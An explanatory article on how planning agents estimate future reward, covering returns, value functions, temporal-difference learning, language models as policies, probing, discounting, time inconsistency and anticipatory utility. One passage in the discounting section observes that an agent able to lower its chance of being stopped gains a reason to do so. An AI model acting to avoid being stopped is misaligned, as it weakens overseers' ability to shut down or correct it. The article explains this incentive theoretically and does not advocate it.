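# How planning agents represent future reward, and what that means for AI alignment

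## How a planning agent estimates future reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act from reward, a numerical signal of how well it is doing. An agent is anything that takes in a situation and picks an action, such as a chess program or a robot that collects empty cans. Most actions bring reward later, if at all, so an agent that plans needs some representation of how good its future will be. The form of that representation matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Whether an agent takes risks, works towards a distant goal or tolerates a shutdown depends partly on how much reward it expects and how that expectation affects its choices.

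### Reward, return and value

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a framework that the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in 1957. At each time step, the agent is in a state $s$, a description that includes everything about the past that is relevant to the future, and it takes an action $a$. The environment then returns a new state $s'$ and a reward $r$, a number that measures how good that step's outcome is for the agent. The agent's policy is the rule, learned or given, that it uses to pick actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

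The reward is a number set by the designer. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move. An agent in a maze might receive −1 for each step before it escapes, so it earns a higher total by escaping sooner. Theorists count the reward as part of the environment even when the agent's own hardware computes it, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The term comes from animal psychology, but here it doesn't imply pleasure.

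An agent that took the largest reward on offer at each step would never sacrifice a pawn. The quantity to maximise is instead the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward loses a tenth of its remaining weight with every step. This is called exponential discounting because the weight shrinks by the same proportion each time (human choices often follow other curves). Discounting keeps the sum of weighted rewards finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The discount factor can also be read as the probability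 that a run continues after each step, because an agent that does not discount but has a one-in-ten chance of stopping each time has the same expected total reward as one that discounts at $\gamma = 0.9$.

The return isn't known until the run is over, so the agent has to work with the expected return. The state value $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action value $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. In practice, an agent has only a value estimate, a forecast of these quantities that may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists "confusing reward with value" first among practical pitfalls. A state can give no reward itself and still have a high value because reward regularly follows it.

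Values at neighbouring states constrain each other. The Bellman equation states the constraint:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\, r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s') \,\bigr]$$

Here $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$. The value of a state is the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the agent might take and their possible outcomes. For the best possible policy, the average over actions is replaced by a maximum, because the agent takes the action that makes the bracketed term largest on average.

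### A corridor of four squares

Suppose an agent always walks right along a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and D, with an exit to the right of D. Stepping through the exit gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

The calculation runs backwards from the exit. Nothing follows the exit, so its value is 0, and the value of D is $10 + 0.9 \times 0 = 10$. From C the agent earns nothing and arrives at D, so C is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. B is worth $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ and A is worth $0.9 \times 8.1 = 7.29$ by the same step.

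A square's value depends on the agent's policy as well as on its location. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at each square to decide whether to go left or right, and stays put if it bumps into the left wall. The corridor and the reward are the same, but the agent now takes longer on average to reach the reward, so the Bellman equation gives lower values throughout.

| Square | Value if the agent always walks right | Value if it tosses a coin |
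|---|---|---|
| A | 7.29 | 2.75 |
| B | 8.10 | 3.36 |
| C | 9.00 | 4.72 |
| D | 10.00 | 7.12 |

Action values can be used to calculate how much expected return an agent loses by making a single mistake. An agent in B that steps left once and then walks right has an expected return of $0.9 \times 7.29 = 6.56$, compared with 8.1 if it goes right immediately. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the state value, so stepping left has an advantage of −1.54. Many training methods use advantages to determine which actions to make more likely.

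So far the arithmetic has assumed a known corridor. An agent that does not know it can learn the same values by walking, using the temporal-difference (TD) error, the change in expected total reward when a new step comes in:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

$V$ is the agent's current estimate. After each step, the agent moves $V(s)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the newer estimate, so $V(s)$ becomes $V(s) + \alpha\delta$. If the agent has learned the values in the middle column, every error is zero. For instance, the error for moving from B to C is $0 + 0.9 \times 9 - 8.1 = 0$.

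Now suppose the exit gives a reward of 20 on one run. The error at D is $20 + 0 - 10 = +10$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate for D rises from 10 to 11. The estimates for the other three squares stay the same on this run, because the agent had already left those squares when it received the unexpected reward. On the next run, the step from C to D produces an error of $0.9 \times 11 - 9 = +0.9$, although that step gives no reward, and the estimate for C rises to 9.09. If the exit then gives its usual 10, the error at D is −1 and its estimate falls to 10.9. The effect of a changed reward moves back through the corridor one square per run, because the agent updates each earlier square using its estimate for the next square, before it reaches the exit.

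### Looking ahead with a model, or acting on learned values

An agent can estimate future reward in two ways. One kind of agent has a model of the world, meaning the probabilities of each next state and reward given a state and an action. It can use the model to compare the likely results of different courses of action before it acts. The other kind has only estimates learned from past experience, and picks the action with the highest estimate.

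*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes dynamic programming and reinforcement learning as ways of solving the Bellman equation that need different information. Dynamic programming, the classical method, requires known transition probabilities and rewards, and updates every state on each sweep. Reinforcement learning from samples requires only observed steps and updates one state at a time. The error in dynamic programming shrinks by a constant factor per sweep. Reinforcement learning converges more slowly, and is no longer generally guaranteed to converge once a neural network replaces the table of values, but it works on problems far too large to sweep. Where dynamic programming is feasible, Rawat generally finds it as good as reinforcement learning or better.

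The two kinds of agent behave differently when the environment changes. Suppose somebody tells the corridor agent that the exit now gives no reward. An agent with a model changes one entry and recomputes, setting all four values to zero before it takes a step. An agent with only learned values cannot use this information. It must walk to the exit and receive no reward, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it takes 22 such visits to bring the estimate for D below 1. The estimate for A lags further behind.

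Psychologists have used the same contrast to ask how animals decide. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, fed the rats pellets freely and afterwards made some of them ill with lithium chloride. When they returned the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, the rats that had been ill pressed it less from the start, even though pressing had never led to illness. The usual explanation is that the rats combined two things they had learned, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets lead to illness, as an agent with a model can. Not all psychologists accept this explanation. A year later Adams reported that practice removes the effect. After the pellets were paired with illness, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed much less, while rats that had made 500 hardly cut back.

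Many artificial agents mix the two methods. Game programs search some moves ahead and apply a learned value estimate to the positions where the search stops. Dyna, a design introduced in 1990, learns a model from experience, then applies the same update rule to simulated steps as to real ones. In a 47-square maze, a Dyna agent with 50 simulated steps per real step needed about three runs to get close to the shortest route, compared with about 25 for the same agent without simulated steps.

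It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which method an agent uses. A noughts-and-crosses program with only a table of learned values will set traps several moves deep for a careless opponent, which looks like foresight.

### Language models as policies

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that these probabilities already make the model a policy. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, chosen from about 32,000 to 128,000 options, and the model's output probabilities are $\pi(a \mid s)$. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring sequences become more likely, and it needs no separate decision-making part.

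In the corresponding decision process, as *Hista and Numca* (2026) sets it out, transitions are deterministic, since choosing a token appends it to the text, and the discount factor is 1. The model receives reward only when it emits its end-of-text token or reaches the length limit. (Once a model calls tools or talks with people, text that it did not choose enters the state, and transitions are no longer deterministic.) *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses nearly the same set-up and defines state values, action values and advantages on it as for any other agent.

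Under those definitions, even half a sentence has a well-defined value. Suppose a model is solving an algebra problem and will receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If 70% of continuations from this point end correctly, the value of the partial text is 0.7. If the next token is a wrong minus sign, after which only 20% succeed, the value drops to 0.2. The TD error at that token is −0.5, even though the model has not yet received any reward.

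A discount factor of 1 also gives the agent no incentive to reach a reward sooner. In the corridor, every square would be worth 10 to an agent that walks right, and a detour would not reduce its return. Language models trained this way have no built-in preference for short answers unless the reward penalises length.

All of this describes the model from outside. Any text generator has a value at each partial text, which is the fraction of its continuations that would succeed, just as any coin has a probability of landing heads. Whether the network estimates that value and uses the estimate depends on its internal computations.

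### Hidden activity, probes and steering

A neural network's hidden activity is the set of intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. In Llama 3 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, each token has a list of 8,192 numbers, and each of the model's 80 layers in turn adds to these numbers. The list can be treated as a vector $h$, a point in 8,192-dimensional space.

A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from that activity. The researcher collects many texts for which the quantity is known, such as whether the final answer was correct, records $h$ for each, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ predicts it. The researcher then judges the probe by its predictions on texts not used in the fitting. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

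Steering tests whether a direction in a network's activity affects its behaviour. The researcher picks a direction $v$, often the probe's weights or the difference between average activity on two sets of texts, and replaces the activity $h$ with $h + cv$ while the network runs. If behaviour shifts in the predicted way as $c$ grows, the direction has some causal role. A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a network, so much of the evidence comes from comparing the effect with that of an unrelated direction.

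Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, also read a model's internal activity and then intervened on it, using somewhat different tools. They had Llama 3 70B play 100 separate runs of a small game, with 30 rounds per run. In each round, two successive choices of left or right led to a reward. A learner that updates its values by TD errors fitted the model's choices better than one that considers only immediate reward. The team trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express hidden activity as a combination of a few active features at a time. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder is not trained to predict a chosen quantity, so the researchers searched its features afterwards for any that tracked the TD error. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58.

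That is a moderate fit, about a third of the variance, and with so many features to search, some match was likely. Demircan and colleagues got better evidence by setting this single feature to zero, after which the model earned less and its choices looked less like those of a TD learner. Zeroing another feature in the same layer, one that did not track the error, had no such effect. Llama was trained only to predict text, so something close to a TD error can arise in a network that nobody designed to compute one.

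### Forecast, payoff and weight

A future reward can affect an agent's choices through the agent's forecast of it, through a reward the agent receives in advance, or through how much the agent discounts it for delay. Everyday phrases such as "looking forward to" don't distinguish between these effects, but they are separate in the corridor example.

The corridor agent's value estimate is only a forecast. The agent goes right at B because C has a higher estimated value than A, but the estimate, however high, adds nothing to the reward the agent receives. Walking from A to the exit yields a single reward of 10, and the agent never collects the estimated values of 7.29, 8.1 and 9 along the way. Similarly, the TD error of +0.9 on the step from C to D corrects an estimate and does not count towards the return. A mistaken forecast can still lead the agent to choose badly.

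A designer could also build an agent that gets reward from the expectation itself. Suppose the agent receives 1.5 for each step it waits in D with the exit still ahead. Leaving at once is worth 10. Waiting one step and then leaving is worth $1.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10.5$, so the agent waits. Economists call this kind of reward anticipatory utility, or savouring when it is positive and dread when it is negative. For an AI system, the terms refer to a state that plays the same role in choice, whether or not the system feels anything.

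The discount factor determines how much a delay reduces the value of a reward. Suppose an agent in A can take an immediate reward of 2 and end the run there. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 declines, because walking on is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. An agent with a factor of 0.5 accepts, because walking on is worth only $0.5^3 \times 10 = 1.25$. Both agents predict a reward of 10 at the exit, and neither gains anything from the prediction itself.

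A value estimate combines the agent's prediction of a reward with the weight it gives that reward, so it can be hard to interpret. An estimate of 7.29 at A could reflect a guaranteed reward of 10 discounted over three steps of delay, or a 72.9% chance of 10 with no discounting. A researcher who finds that number in an agent's hidden activity has to vary the odds and the delay separately to learn which explanation is right.

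## Discounting and consistency over time

A discount factor of 0.9 can have several explanations. The agent may prefer earlier rewards, its run may end before a reward arrives, or its designer may have chosen the number because the learning algorithm works better with it. The value calculation is the same in each case, but the agent's behaviour can differ once its circumstances change.

### Three reasons to discount

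An agent that does not discount but faces a 10% chance of stopping after each step collects the next reward for certain, the following one with probability 0.9, the one after that with probability 0.81, and so on. Its expected return is therefore the same as that of an agent that discounts at 0.9. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that the two agents have identical action values for every policy, state and action. The probabilities add up to 10, so the first agent has an expected horizon of 10 steps, though it has a 35% chance of reaching an eleventh reward.

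The equivalence holds only if no action changes the chance of ending. If the agent could cut that chance from 10% to 5%, it would expect 20 rewards instead of 10, which gives it a reason to do so. An agent that discounts at 0.9 purely from preference, in a run that never ends, has no such reason. When both kinds of discounting apply, their factors multiply. An agent with a preference factor of 0.9 and a 10% per-step chance of termination behaves as if its factor were 0.81, and its horizon shrinks to about five steps.

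Economists usually take the preference reading. As Rawat explains, they treat the discount factor as a fact about a person and estimate it from that person's choices. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) report that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those observed in people and animals. Their explanation also includes other hazards, such as food spoiling, and changes in the unit used to measure rewards, such as inflation.

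Impatience is hard to measure, because an agent's decision to wait depends on how fast it expects the reward to grow as well as on how steeply it discounts the future. Suppose a reward starts at 0 and grows by 1 per step. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, collecting it after nine steps or after ten is equally good, and both are better than any other time. Beyond that, another step's growth no longer makes up for the discount. An agent that collects earlier may be more impatient, or may just expect the growth to slow down.

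In reinforcement learning, the designer normally sets $\gamma$ by trial and error. Any value below 1 guarantees that the error in dynamic programming shrinks with every sweep. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) adds that discounting reduces the noise from distant rewards and makes learning more stable. So a low $\gamma$ in a training script is weak evidence that the designer wanted a short-sighted agent.

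### Koopmans's axioms

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, asked whether impatience has to be assumed at all. He considered an agent that ranks programmes, meaning endless sequences of outcomes with one outcome per period, and he placed these conditions on the ranking:

- Continuity: a small change in the outcomes makes only a small change in the programme's utility.
- Sensitivity: a change in the first outcome alone can change the programme's utility.
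- Independence: the ranking of outcomes in the first period does not depend on what comes later, and the ranking of later outcomes does not depend on the first.
- Stationarity: if two programmes start with the same outcome, deleting it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Bounds: a best and a worst programme exist.

None of these axioms includes a preference for earlier outcomes, yet Koopmans proved that together they imply one, at least for broad classes of programmes. With a stronger form of independence, utility becomes a sum of per-period utilities weighted by $1, \gamma, \gamma^2$ and so on, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Stationarity makes the ratio between neighbouring weights constant. The ratio has to be below 1 because an endless run of good outcomes would otherwise have no finite utility. Koopmans's analysis also unintentionally limited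 how large per-period utility could be. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) removed that limit.

Stationarity concerns a ranking made on a single date. What the agent will want tomorrow depends on how its weights move as time passes.

### A plan that reverses

Suppose an agent can choose, at any time up to day 10, between a reward of 10 on day 10 and a reward of 15 on day 12. It weights each reward by $1/(1 + \text{delay in days})$. This is called hyperbolic discounting, and the weight falls steeply at first and then flattens as the delay grows. Psychologists have fitted this curve to the choices of people, monkeys, rats and pigeons.

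| Viewed from | Hyperbolic: 10 on day 10 | Hyperbolic: 15 on day 12 | Exponential: 10 on day 10 | Exponential: 15 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 3.49 | 4.24 |
| Day 7 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 7.29 | 8.86 |
| Day 10 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 12.15 |

On day 0 the hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the 15. By day 7 it is indifferent, and on day 10 it takes the 10. This is time inconsistency, because the agent departs from its plan without learning anything new about the rewards or their dates. The extra two days multiply the reward's weight by 11/13, or about 0.85, when viewed from day 0, but by 1/3 when viewed from day 10.

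Suppose an agent can receive a reward of 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 12. With an exponential weight of 0.9 per day, it prefers the 15 both at the start and on day 10, because two extra days always multiply the weight by 0.81. A less patient agent can also be consistent. At 0.8 per day, the 15 is worth only 9.6 on day 10, so the agent would choose the 10 from the start and never change its mind.

### Which weights keep an agent to its plan

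Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a consumer who spreads a fixed stock over time and may revise the plan at any moment. He distinguished between weighting a future pleasure by its calendar date and weighting it by how far away it is. Champagne next 26 September may matter because that day is the drinker's birthday, or because of how soon it will come. Only weighting by distance can lead the consumer to change the plan, since the distance shrinks as the day approaches. Strotz proved that a consumer who weights by distance will keep to every plan only if the weights have the exponential form $k^t$. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

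Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended this to agents whose weights change with age in any way at all. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent, at step $k$, gives to a reward at step $t$. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

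An agent stays consistent over time only if its later weights are a rescaled copy of its original ones. Its choice between two rewards of given sizes and dates depends only on the ratio of their weights, which rescaling preserves. If a ratio changes, some pair of rewards will make the agent switch its choice. The 10 and the 15 are such a pair, because 10/15 lies between the hyperbolic agent's early ratio of 0.85 and its late ratio of 0.33.

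The condition rules out the sliding horizon, a harmless-looking design in which an agent counts the next few rewards in full and ignores the rest. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that counts only the current step and the next, and can collect a reward once, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At the first step it compares 1/2 with 2/3 and plans to collect at the second. At the second step it also counts the 3/4, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting forever and earns nothing. The reward of 3/4 had a weight of 0 at the first step and 1 at the second, which violates the condition because no rescaling turns 0 into 1. An exponential agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ would take the reward at the third step.

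With a fixed lifetime, the agent instead counts every reward up to, say, step 10 and none after that. At step 5, the rewards from steps 5 to 10 have the same weights as they had at step 1, so the condition holds with $\alpha_k = 1$. The agent waits until step 10, as it planned, and collects 10/11. However, the designer must know the lifetime in advance. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives its agents a fixed lifetime to avoid inconsistency. Language-model training with a discount factor of 1 and a length limit has the same form, so its objective is also consistent. A trained model's choices about delay may still follow a different curve.

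Game programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have sliding horizons. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as those caused by rounding errors, reduce the agent's reward only slightly.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

An inconsistent agent's behavior depends on whether it foresees that its preferences will reverse. A naive agent assumes its later self will keep the weights it now gives to rewards at each date, while a sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly and plans around them.

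*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) simulated a naive and a sophisticated agent, both with hyperbolic weights, on a grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Both agents preferred the café at first. The naive agent took the shortest route, which passed a doughnut shop, and stopped there. The sophisticated agent took a longer route that avoided the shop.

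The distinction matters when inferring what people want from what they do. In another test, the researchers ran their inference program on an agent that chose the doughnut shop on two trips out of three. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, because temptation could explain the doughnut trips. A program that assumed consistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the café trip as random error.

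A sophisticated agent may also give up some reward to restrict its later choices, which Strotz called precommitment. In the example above, the agent knows on day 0 that it will end up taking the 10, which is worth 0.91 to it now. A binding promise to wait for the 15 would be worth 1.15, so the agent would give up as much as 0.24 of immediate reward to make that promise. The naive agent would give up nothing, since it expects to wait anyway. By day 10 the bound agent would give up as much as 5 to be released, so the promise is useful only if nobody will accept that offer. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although being paid sooner would have let him earn interest. He thought uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities kept people from binding themselves more often.

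If the agent can't bind itself, it can choose the best plan among those it will actually carry out. Strotz called this consistent planning, and Lattimore and Hutter treat it as a game in which each time step is a separate player with its own weights. They prove that such a game always has an equilibrium, a policy from which no single player gains by deviating, but it may have several. The cashing-in example has two. The agent either cashes in at the first opportunity and gets 1/2, or waits one step and gets 2/3, and both are better than the zero the naive agent gets.

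Sophisticated agents, which foresee their own inconsistency, can still be harmed by it. Economists often model this inconsistency with quasi-hyperbolic weights, introduced by David Laibson, which are exponential except that every future reward takes one extra cut relative to the present. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that even sophisticated agents with these weights save less than exponential ones.

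### Is inconsistency always irrational?

Strotz did not think it plainly irrational for a person's best plan to change, provided the person takes the change into account. He compared the person over time to a series of different people, none of whom has an obvious right to overrule the others. A more ambitious defence derives the hyperbolic discount curve from reasonable beliefs about risk.

Fedus and colleagues set out the argument, which the researcher Peter Sozou published in 1998. Suppose that a run ends at a constant rate $\lambda$ per day, but the agent does not know $\lambda$. If its beliefs about $\lambda$ follow an exponential distribution with mean $k$, its expected chance of surviving for $t$ days is

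$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

With $k = 1$, this is the hyperbolic weight from the example. The curve flattens because a run that has lasted a long time is probably safe, so another day adds little risk.

This justifies the weights on day 0 but not the reversal. An agent that is still running on day 10 has learned something about $\lambda$. The updating rule in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) lowers its expected rate of termination from 1 per day to 1/11 per day. Its chance of lasting two more days is then 11/13, not 1/3, so the 15 is worth 12.7 and the agent waits as planned. It would switch to the 10 only if it failed to update on its survival. The updated weights are the original ones multiplied by 11, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires.

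Fedus and colleagues imagine a stranger who offers \$1 million now or \$1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money now, yet would choose \$1.1 million in 366 days over \$1 million in 365. These answers show that discount rates fall with delay, and people who give them may simply doubt that the stranger will keep a promise overnight. Someone who gives both answers on the same day has not abandoned any plan. To show inconsistency, an experimenter would have to return after a year and offer the second choice again.

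The same issue affects artificial agents. Fedus and colleagues trained agents that act on hyperbolic values, which they computed by blending exponential values for many discount factors. In a test with a single choice between paths and an unknown hazard, the blend predicted the value of each path with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for any single discount factor they tried. The agent chose only once, so it could not reverse its choice later. In longer tasks, an agent has to take into account how long it has already survived, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* criticises their method for leaving this out. Its own time-consistent version learned faster and earned more reward. Fedus and colleagues' agent beat a strong baseline on 14 of 19 Atari games, but an agent that learned the same set of values and acted on an exponential one did about as well, so the gain apparently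 came from learning over many horizons rather than from acting on hyperbolic values.

Plans can also become inconsistent even when nobody's weights change. Kydland and Prescott show in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government with a fixed objective can fail to achieve it by making the best decision at each moment, because other people anticipate those decisions. A government may want no houses on a flood plain and announce that it won't build dams there. But once houses exist, building dams is the best choice, so people who foresee this build houses anyway. The government, like the sophisticated agent, would do better with a binding rule than by relying on its later judgement. Savouring can also make an agent depart from its plan, even if the agent discounts exponentially.

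## Savouring and dread as utility from waiting

A person who has booked a holiday for August may enjoy thinking about it from May onwards. In 1789 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham listed pleasures and pains of expectation among the ingredients of utility. The economist William Stanley Jevons later wrote that pleasure and pain come from remembering past events, sensing present ones and anticipating future ones. He thought anticipation mattered most in economics, because people build up stocks of goods largely for the pleasure of expecting to use them.

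Later economists mostly left this out. In their standard model, people discount the future at a positive rate, so they want good things early and bad things late. *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (Loewenstein, 1987) points out that people often do the reverse. They put off a holiday, keep a bottle of champagne for years or bring a dental appointment forward. Strotz had studied people who act more impulsively than they planned, and Loewenstein wanted a model that also covered people who wait longer than discounting can explain.

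### Loewenstein's model

Suppose that a person at time 0 knows that an event will begin at time $T$ and last for a duration $L$. While it lasts, it gives a constant utility $U(x)$, where $x$ is whatever the person consumes. $U(x)$ is negative if the event is unpleasant. At any earlier time $t$, the person also gets anticipatory utility:

$$U^A_t = \alpha \int_T^{T+L} e^{-\delta(\tau - t)}\, U(x)\, d\tau = \frac{\alpha}{\delta}\, U(x)\, e^{-\delta(T-t)}\bigl(1 - e^{-\delta L}\bigr)$$

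The integral adds up the utility of each moment $\tau$ of the event, discounted by how far off that moment is. $\alpha$ sets the strength of anticipation and is higher for events that are easy to imagine vividly. $\delta$ sets how quickly anticipation fades with distance, so a person with a low $\delta$ savours or dreads things that are a long way off. $T - t$ is the time left to wait. The last bracket grows with the length of the event, but more and more slowly, because later moments are further away.

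Jevons had similarly described the anticipation of a holiday as stronger if the holiday will be longer or more enjoyable, and as rising slowly at first and then faster until the eve of departure.

The person also has an ordinary discount rate $r$, which applies to utility of every kind, including the utility of anticipation. A rate of 0.01 per day corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.99 per day. Loewenstein assumes that $\delta$ is greater than $r$, because people save for a retirement that they do not yet savour. The value at time 0 of an event that starts at $T$ is then

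$$V(T) = \int_0^T U^A_t\, e^{-rt}\, dt + \int_T^{T+L} U(x)\, e^{-rt}\, dt.$$

The first integral is the utility of waiting and the second is the utility of the event. Solving the integrals gives

$$V(T) = U(x)\left[\frac{\alpha\,(1 - e^{-\delta L})}{\delta(\delta - r)}\bigl(e^{-rT} - e^{-\delta T}\bigr) + \frac{1 - e^{-rL}}{r}\, e^{-rT}\right].$$

### When it pays to wait

A good event is worth delaying if $V(T)$ rises as $T$ moves up from zero. Its slope at that point is

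$$\left.\frac{dV}{dT}\right|_{T=0} = U(x)\left[\frac{\alpha}{\delta}\bigl(1 - e^{-\delta L}\bigr) - \bigl(1 - e^{-rL}\bigr)\right].$$

The first term is the savouring that the person gains from a short delay, and the second is the loss from having the event later. The person should therefore wait if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\delta}\bigl(1 - e^{-\delta L}\bigr) > 1 - e^{-rL}.$$

For a very brief event, $1 - e^{-\delta L}$ is close to $\delta L$ and $1 - e^{-rL}$ is close to $rL$. The condition becomes $\alpha L > rL$, or $\alpha > r$. The fading rate $\delta$ cancels, so it affects how long the person should wait but not whether to wait.

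Take $r = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$ per day, and a brief pleasure worth 1 if it happens now. Its value at a delay of $T$ days is

$$V(T) = e^{-0.01T} + \frac{0.2}{0.49}\bigl(e^{-0.01T} - e^{-0.5T}\bigr).$$

| Days until the event | Value of the event | Value of anticipation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 1.15 |
| 5.5 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 1.31 |
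| 10 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1.27 |
| 34 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

The pleasure is worth most when it is about 5.5 days away, at about 1.31 times its immediate value. Longer delays add little savouring, because the person hardly thinks about an event weeks away. Even without discounting, total savouring could not exceed $\alpha/\delta$, or 0.4. Discounting also keeps reducing the value of both the savouring and the pleasure itself as the delay grows.

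For a brief pain, the same numbers apply with a minus sign. Its utility is −1.00 if the person takes it now, −1.27 if they take it in 10 days and −0.77 if they take it in 60 days. The person should get it over with at once unless they can put it off for more than about 34 days. Loewenstein saw this pattern in visits to the dentist. People stay away for as long as they can, but when a reminder card arrives and limits the delay, they ask for the first available appointment.

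At these rates, the condition for waiting fails once an event lasts longer than about 51 days, so the person should start a longer pleasure immediately and put off a longer harm for as long as possible. Loewenstein's example of a lasting harm is losing a leg, which people want to delay rather than get over with.

These results make discount rates hard to infer from behaviour. Suppose an observer who did not know about savouring saw this person value a pleasure at 1.31 when it was 5.5 days away and at 1.00 when it was immediate. The observer would infer a discount rate of about −5% per day, although the true rate is +1%. Loewenstein therefore kept the word "discounting" for $r$ and used "devaluing" for the change in an event's value with delay.

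### Kisses, shocks and money

Loewenstein asked 30 undergraduates the most they would pay now to obtain or avoid each of five things: gaining \$4, losing \$4, losing \$1,000, a non-lethal electric shock, and a kiss from a film star of their choice. They answered for an immediate event and for delays of up to ten years, assuming the event was certain to happen. The table gives the average payment as a multiple of what each student would pay for the immediate event.

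| Delay | To obtain the kiss | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 24 hours | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| 3 days | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| 1 year | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 years | 0.64 | 1.84 |

The students valued the kiss most when it was three days away, and they would pay most to avoid the shock when it was ten years away. They discounted money in the usual way. Loewenstein suggested this might be because people can borrow and save, so the date of a payment need not determine when they enjoy the money.

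The averages are imprecise (the 1.78 for the kiss has a standard error of 0.49), and no student actually expected a kiss or a shock. The two curves are also hard to fit with one set of parameters. The value of the kiss peaked within days, while the shock hardly changed over three days and then kept getting worse for ten years. Changing $\alpha$ for the shock would not explain this, because $\alpha$ affects the amount of anticipation but not how fast it builds up with delay. The students would need a much lower $\delta$ for the shock, which would mean that they dread outcomes much further ahead than they savour them.

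Loewenstein considered two other reasons to delay a pleasure, preparation and scarcity, but neither seems to explain waiting three days for a film star's kiss. Preparing for the kiss, for example by gargling or finding a dimly lit room, seems unlikely to take three days rather than one. Raspberries are worth more in winter because they are scarcer then, but a film star's kiss is just as scarce today as in three days.

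In a later survey he replaced the shock with a dull job. He asked 37 people for the lowest immediate cash payment they would accept to spend three hours cleaning 100 hamster cages. On average they wanted \$30 to do it in the next week and \$37 to do it in a year, and only two asked for less for the later date. Someone who only discounted the future unpleasantness would accept less to do the job later. Dread would explain the higher price, though some respondents may have disliked committing to a week so far ahead.

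Loewenstein also asked 37 undergraduates when they would rather have dinner at a fancy French restaurant, and 84% chose next weekend over this weekend. When he added a lobster dinner on the third weekend to both options, 57% preferred the French dinner this weekend. The lobster dinner was the same either way, so under the stronger form of Koopmans's independence condition it should have made no difference. Loewenstein's explanation is that the students would already be savouring the lobster by the second weekend, so another treat would add more on the first. They may also like to spread treats out.

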